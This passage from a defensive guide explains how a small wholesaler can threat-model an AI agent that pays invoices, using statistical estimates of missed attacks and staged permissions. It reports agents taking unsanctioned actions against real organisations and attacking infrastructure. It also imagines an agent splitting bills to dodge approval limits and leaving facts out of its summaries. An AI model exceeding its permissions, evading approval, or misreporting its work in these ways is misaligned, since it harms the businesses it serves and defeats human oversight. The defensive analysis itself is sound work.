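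None of this gives the wholesaler a rate it could use. The most alarming figure comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise, the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's cybersecurity safeguards were off. An agent that pays invoices works under very different conditions, and the published cases don't show how many ordinary tasks agents completed without trouble.

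### Is an agent an insider?

Companies already plan for *insider threats*, which come from people with legitimate access. These include thieves, careless employees, and employees whose accounts criminals have taken over. People disagree about whether it helps to treat an agent as another insider.

The best argument for treating the agent as a source of threat is that insider controls work whatever the motive. A company gives each employee only the access the job needs, separates the person who adds a supplier from the person who pays it, keeps records that staff can't edit, and can withdraw access quickly. These controls work whether an agent has made a mistake, followed instructions a criminal hid in text, or found a shortcut. In *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company* (Palmer, 2026), Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace says OpenAI's models "did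 not need malicious intent to cause harm". A company that waits for evidence of bad intentions before limiting an agent's access will therefore act too late.

The best argument against treating an agent as an insider is that insider controls rely partly on how people behave. Employees fear dismissal and prosecution, they get tired, and most would refuse to join a colleague's crime. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face within hours. Agents that run the same model also tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the standard control of having a second person check the work. If two clerks each independently miss 10 per cent of bad payments, together they miss only 1 per cent, but two copies of one model that overlook the same payments still miss 10 per cent.

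People also usually know where their job ends. A locksmith hired to test one shop's door doesn't try the shop next door, and few employees would mistake another company's live systems for a training exercise. But Sophos, a security company, warns that authorising an AI model to attack one target "does not bound where it goes". When Anthropic investigated its own earlier incidents, it found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

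An agent's behaviour can also change much faster than an employee's. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, running agents with the instructions and surrounding software from its products cut the rate at which they attacked infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. That is encouraging, but it means a good record under one set of instructions is weak evidence of how an agent will behave under another.

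The wholesaler should therefore apply its limits on staff access to the agent, but the comparison with staff is misleading for deciding how far to trust it. The wholesaler shouldn't count a second copy of the same model as an independent reviewer, or assume that an agent will hesitate where a clerk would.

### Adding the agent to the wholesaler's list

The analyst can now go through the five properties for the accounts-payable agent. In every row below, all the suppliers are honest and no outsider has tampered with anything.

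| Property | What she writes down | A threat it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Clear all bills today", even after the clerk has gone home | The agent splits a large bill to avoid asking for approval |
| Knowledge | The £5,000 limit, and which summaries the clerk approves quickly | It leaves a missing delivery out of the summary |
| Access | The bank key, the mailbox, and the web through the research sub-agent | It asks a supplier to reissue one large invoice as two small ones |
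| Persistence | Repeated attempts, and notes that last between sessions | It saves a note that split bills go through faster |
| Contact | The sub-agent, and any store that both can write to | It asks the sub-agent to confirm a missing order, and treats a guess as proof |

The fourth threat resembles how OpenAI's message board began. OpenAI found that in some training runs, agents first left notes in shared systems as a kind of external memory, and other agents later came across them. The wholesaler has only one main agent, but its memory lets Friday's session leave advice for Monday's. Searching the memory for text from outsiders would miss the note about split bills, because the agent wrote it while doing its job.

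She can also list the agent's own task as a starting point for paths of influence, alongside emails, invoices and web pages. This adds 12 candidate paths, but she can rule out two because only the sub-agent can open web pages. She can check the other ten in less than an hour. For each, she asks what the agent might do to finish the task if the permitted way were blocked, much as she looked for unsafe control actions when working backwards from harm.

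Then she can test what the agent does when the permitted way to pay is blocked. On the test copy of the agent, with its dummy bank, she switches off the approval screen, supplies a genuine bill for £9,000, and tells the agent to clear everything by five o'clock. The agent should leave the bill unpaid and send a message explaining why. She should give it plenty of time, since a short test might end before it looks for another way to pay, and then check the bank's log, the sent mail and the memory. If she finds two payments of £4,500, the company needs the daily limit on payments to each supplier. The agent also needs an instruction that it may finish with a bill unpaid.

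## Estimating what was missed and deciding when to revise

The analyst has looked for threats to the accounts-payable agent in several ways, and each has turned up something the others missed. To estimate how many threats are still missing, she can use the overlap between two people's lists or the number of kinds of attack her testers have seen only once.

### Comparing two lists

*Capture–recapture* comes from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a pond, a biologist catches 100, marks them and puts them back. If a tenth of the next catch has marks, the first 100 were probably about a tenth of all the fish, so the pond holds about 1,000.

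Suppose the analyst and a colleague list threats separately. She finds 20, he finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. He found half of her threats, so he probably found about half of all the threats, which makes 30 in total. If the lists contain *n₁* and *n₂* threats, with *m* in common, the formula is:

**estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

Together the two lists contain 25 different threats, so about five are missing from both.

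Truong-Le and colleagues' review of attacks provides a larger example, because two coders extracted attacks from its sources independently. They produced 280 and 251 records, with 164 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 280 × 251 ÷ 164 ≈ 429. The coders had 367 different records between them, which suggests that both missed about 62. The estimate covers only attacks described in the same set of papers, not attacks that nobody has published.

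Even for those papers, 429 is probably much too high. After settling the disagreements, the reviewers had 284 attacks, 83 fewer than the coders' combined total. The coders had sometimes named the same attack differently, or disagreed about whether a description covered one attack or two. Each such difference leaves a match uncounted, which makes *m* too small and the estimate too large. The table shows how much the estimate depends on what the 83 surplus records were.

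| What the 83 records were | Matches | Estimated total | Missed by both coders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, separate attacks | 164 | 429 | 62 |
| Mistakes, each made by one coder | 164 | 305 | 21 |
| Attacks that both coders found but recorded differently | 247 | 285 | 1 |

The second row assumes that the mistakes were spread in proportion to each coder's unmatched records. The truth is probably a mixture of the second and third rows, so the coders may have missed very little.

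False entries can distort the estimate just as badly. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, works out the case where one list is complete and correct. The estimate is then the true total divided by the other list's precision, so if half of that list is wrong, the estimate is twice the true total. The analyst and her colleague should therefore remove incorrect threats and agree on names before they count matches.

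The formula can also underestimate the total, because some threats are easier to find than others. Suppose a system has 50 obvious threats and 50 obscure ones, and two people each find 80 per cent of the obvious threats and 20 per cent of the obscure ones. Each list then has 50 threats, and 34 are on both. The formula gives a total of about 74, and the lists contain 66 different threats, so about eight seem to be missing. In fact 34 are missing, and 32 of those are obscure. This error matters more to the wholesaler, since unrecorded attacks are likely to be obscure.

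*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for differences between bugs, between the people looking for them, or both. But these versions may need more people than a small company has. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four inspectors. With only two people, the analyst should remove mistakes and duplicates before treating the result as even a rough minimum.

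Another approach is to plant flaws and see how many the testers find, which *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) mentions as a way to measure their progress. If testers find seven of ten planted flaws and 21 real ones, the system probably has about 30 real flaws. But somebody had to think of the planted flaws, so they may be easier to find than the real ones.

### The chance that the next attack is new

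Counting missing threats doesn't show how likely anyone is to encounter one. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) argues that most existing methods count software defects, when users need to know the chance of encountering one. For attacks, an analyst can estimate that chance from test results using the Good-Turing method.

Suppose testers attack a copy of the agent and succeed 200 times. The analyst sorts the successes into 40 types, of which 18 occurred once and six occurred twice. The *Good–Turing* estimate is:

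**chance that the next success is a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ successes = 18 ÷ 200 = 9%**

This is because when we remove one of the 200 successes at random, its type is missing from the other 199 only if it is one of the 18 types seen once. That happens 18 times in 200, or 9 per cent of the time.

A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a minimum for the number of types that nobody has seen:

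**unseen types ≥ (types seen once)² ÷ (2 × types seen twice) = 18² ÷ 12 = 27**

If many types occurred once and few occurred twice, most types are probably rare, and the testers are likely to have missed a lot of them. If 18 types, rather than six, had occurred twice, the estimated minimum number of missed types would be only nine.

Together, the two results suggest that at least about 27 unseen types share 9 per cent of future successes, so each accounts on average for at most about one success in 300. The next 100 successes would probably reveal no more than nine new types. The analyst might do better to hire testers with different habits than to pay the same ones for another week.

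These estimates depend on how she defines a type. If she counted each of the 63 nearly identical attacks from Gray Swan's second competition as a separate type, many more types would appear only once, and the estimated chance of a new type would be much too high. If the testers copy each other's tricks, the estimate will be too low, because methods that would have appeared once appear several times.

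Sorting is easier in *fuzzing*, where software generates huge numbers of inputs, sends them to a program and records what each one does. *STADS* (2018) treats fuzzing as a search for new species. For attacks on an agent, a person has to judge whether two are the same type, so the analyst should write down her sorting rule before she sees the results.

### When every test passes

The analyst might run 1,000 tests without a single wrong payment. That doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 1,000 clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.3 per cent. This gives the *rule of three*:

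**highest plausible failure rate after n clean tests ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The result is a 95 per cent upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. But if the agent handles 200 invoices a month, a rate of 0.3 per cent would mean about seven wrong payments a year. To rule out more than one a year with the same confidence, the analyst would need about 7,200 clean tests.

Systems that handle more requests need far more testing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model with a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer will give one a day on average if it answers a million requests a day. Ruling out a rate higher than one in a million would take three million tests with no harmful answers.

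The tests also have to resemble what the agent will face. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models without trying to bypass their safety training. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered harmfully 1.6 per cent of the time. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests. Testing an agent once on each of a thousand invoices can therefore miss behaviour that appears only occasionally. Small changes in wording could also change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a thousand passes on one invoice show little about how the agent will handle others.

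### Attackers who adapt and agents that change

All three methods assume that the future will resemble the sample. Attackers and the company itself can both make that untrue.

| Method | If attackers adapt | If the company changes the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Capture–recapture | They look for the threats missing from both lists, so even a short list of missing threats may be enough for them | Neither list covers threats created by the change |
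| Good–Turing and Chao | They avoid the types that testers have already found | Some old types stop working, and new ones appear |
| Rule of three | They search for the rare wording that works and then reuse it | The clean tests were of a different system |

*Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states that the Good–Turing estimate applies only if the attacker's resources and tools are similar to the tester's or worse. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on published defences show how much more a tailored attack can achieve.

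Even fixing the known problems changes what the estimates mean. If the wholesaler blocks all 40 types of attack, the next successful one must be new. The 9 per cent figure still suggests that the same testers would now succeed about a tenth as often, provided that the fixes work and create no new flaws. But it doesn't measure how often a criminal who knows about the fixes would succeed.

Capture–recapture has a similar problem with software that changes quickly. *Vulnerability Forecasting* describes a proposal in which one team finds flaws but leaves them unfixed so that a second team can look for them too. The method suits code that stays the same. If programmers add flaws faster than anyone fixes them, the estimate is out of date before it is much use.

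### Ranking threats with no history

Even a good estimate of what is missing doesn't show which known threats deserve attention first. Insurers normally rank risks by how often they have happened, but nobody has records of how often invoices corrupt agents' memories. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for catastrophes caused by advanced AI, and a company could adapt it to smaller harms.

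One group writes a detailed scenario, and a separate group of underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost. A co-ordinating agency combines these estimates with evidence from real events, publishes the results, and asks for another scenario. The scenarios should include points where a different decision would have prevented the loss, because those are places to add a defence.

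The separation is meant to keep people from judging a scenario likely because it is frightening. The writers need to imagine things that have never happened, or they may fall into what Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far. The underwriters need to be sceptical. Somebody who does both jobs may become attached to a scenario and overestimate its chances.

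The method has a partial precedent in American terrorism insurance. The government has asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across Atlanta. The government specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. No such attack has happened. But the insurers were estimating mainly losses, so the exercise provides little evidence that they can estimate the probability of such an attack, which is harder.

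Carpenter and colleagues support their proposal with a mathematical model, not a trial. In the model, an analyst who doesn't write scenarios notices only some of the risks she could have imagined. If she notices 40 per cent of them, her estimate of the losses they cause is 60 per cent too low. This result follows from the assumption that she misses risks when she doesn't write scenarios, so it doesn't show that real scenario writers would think of the right ones. They may favour dramatic events, or events like those they already know. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge these problems and say the best way to find out whether the method is useful is to try it.

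The wholesaler could try it in an afternoon. The analyst writes three one-page scenarios, and the accounts manager, an insurance broker and a colleague from another company estimate how often each scenario would happen and what it would cost. The figures below are invented, and the ranges cover all three people's answers.

| Scenario | Times a year | Loss each time | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
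| A false account number in memory redirects several payments | 0.02–0.2 | £20,000 | £400–£4,000 |
| A supplier's repeated praise of itself leads staff to overpay for paper | 0.1–0.5 | £9,000 | £900–£4,500 |
| The agent splits a bill to avoid asking for approval | 2–6 | £100 | £200–£600 |

The ranges for the first two overlap so much that we can't tell from the estimates which is worse. Averaging the estimates would give a neat ranking but hide the disagreement. The analyst should instead ask whether any figure in the range would change her decision. If phoning suppliers to confirm new account numbers costs £240 a year in staff time and stops nearly all the redirected payments, it is worth doing even at the lowest estimate. She needs better estimates only for defences that would be worthwhile at one end of the range but not the other.

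### Forecasting what a model will rarely do

For some threats, tests can give better estimates than experts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) presents a way to predict harmful behaviour that is too rare to appear in a small test. It works because a request can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer even if it hasn't produced one yet.

1. Give the model several hundred requests and measure the chance that each produces the harmful behaviour.
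2. Pick out the ten requests with the highest chances.
3. Plot those chances against the number of requests needed to find one that high. On a suitable logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the number of requests expected in use.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk from the most dangerous of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is accurate enough to separate a serious risk from a negligible one, but a forecast of 1 per cent would meet that standard if the true figure were anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Across a wider range of settings, 72 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and about a third were too low.

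Measuring small probabilities by repetition takes many samples, so Angell and colleagues altered a model's internal workings to make harmful answers common, then corrected for how much more likely the altered model was to give each answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it is more useful to AI developers than to a company that rents a model.

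Neither method predicts a kind of attack that nobody has imagined, because somebody has to name the behaviour first. The test requests also have to resemble the real ones, and Jones and colleagues assumed that attackers don't adapt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains that forecasts tend to be too low if real use includes a rare kind of input that was absent from the tests. If a model's behaviour on common inputs reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecast based only on common inputs can work. An invoice with a new kind of hidden instruction could easily be such an input.

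A simpler way to forecast misbehaviour is to run a new model on a sample of real past requests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), the rates predicted this way correlated at 0.91 with the actual rates, on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation may arise because some kinds of misbehaviour are always more common than others. Where rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation was a more accurate guide than the previous model's rate in only three of nine cases. For larger changes, which a company most needs to know about, it was more accurate in eight of eleven. The wholesaler could similarly run last month's invoices through a new model on its test copy before switching.

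### When to reopen the threat model

A new AI model is one of several changes that can make an old threat model wrong. The analyst doesn't need to start again each time, but she should redo the parts the change affects.

| Event | What may have changed | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | Its description and results can influence the agent, and it may add a power | Paths that pass through the tool |
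| New memory, or new rules for recalling notes | Hostile content can wait longer or reach more tasks | Tests that run over several sessions |
| A new sub-agent | Text and authority pass between agents | Limits on the agents as a group |
| A new permission or a higher limit | A path that was impossible may now be open, or cost more | The reasons for crossing out paths |
| A different or stronger model | It may find a way round a limit that the old model never tried | Old attack scripts and the blocked-payment test |
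| Behaviour that nobody can explain | The diagram or an assumption may be wrong | The part of the diagram where the behaviour began |

Some changes happen without anyone at the wholesaler asking for them. A supplier of AI models may update a model without changing its name, or a tool's maker may rewrite the tool's description. The software should record the version of each part and alert the analyst when one changes.

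Other people may also come to depend on the agent more than its designers intended. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only at installation. Over time, other agents start to trust its output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The analyst should therefore reopen the threat model when somebody finds a new use for the agent's output, even if the agent itself hasn't changed.

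Unexplained behaviour is the hardest trigger to apply because agents often do slightly odd things. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, and a way for users to report surprises. Staff can then compare each report with the record of what the agent did. The analyst could reopen the threat model if nobody can explain an event within a day or so, or if the explanation contradicts something she wrote down. The second condition matters because OpenAI's staff found an explanation for the June alert but let the test continue.

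Small changes can add up without any one of them seeming important, so a full review once a year is still sensible.

### Faster catalogues

New catalogue entries are another reason to revisit the threat model. ATLAS is now released monthly, so the analyst could spend half an hour each month checking new entries against her diagram. According to Cunningham and Dotter, MITRE has also made it easier for outsiders to submit techniques, defences and case studies. They add that it has produced its first Rapid Response Report, a faster way to analyse a major AI incident and advise defenders.

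Easier submissions and rapid reports could shorten the time needed to gather evidence and name an attack. In the earlier backlog example, which uses invented figures, shortening those two stages by a month would cut the number of unrecorded attacks from 26 to 22. The real reduction is unknown because Cunningham and Dotter describe what MITRE has produced but not how much sooner attacks now reach the catalogue.

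MITRE has also built a searchable map of the connections in ATLAS and plans an AI agent to answer questions from it. These tools may help defenders find existing entries, such as when an analyst misses one because she uses a different name for the attack.

### The Five Eyes guidance

Six cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) also warn against relying on catalogues alone in their joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced the guidance on 1 May.

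The agencies recommend threat modelling with up-to-date lists such as ATLAS and OWASP's, but acknowledge that these may miss some attacks unique to agents. Their claim that existing frameworks concentrate on language models was a little out of date when published, since ATLAS had included memory poisoning and the misuse of agents' tools for months. The broader warning is still right, because a list can include some attacks on agents and miss many others.

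The agencies recommend STPA and its security version for looking beyond the lists, and CAST, a related method, for investigating incidents. They also want companies to test agents with different tools, models and levels of access, share information about threats, and get regular outside reviews of systems with powerful permissions. The people who design or run a system, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

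The guidance contains more than a hundred recommendations, with little indication of which matter most, so a small company would struggle to follow them all. Some also need to be applied with care. For example, the agencies suggest having redundant agents check each other's output, but agents that run the same model may make the same mistakes.

The agencies' most demanding advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. The wholesaler's agent, which holds bank details and pays bills of up to £5,000 without asking, probably wouldn't meet that standard. An owner could reasonably object that the agent is useful mainly because it pays bills, and that people make costly mistakes too. But the agencies also recommend giving an agent access and independence in stages, and withdrawing them if something goes wrong. The wholesaler could begin by having the agent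 prepare payments for a clerk to make, then let it make payments of up to £500 to confirmed accounts, and raise the limit only after rechecking the threat model.
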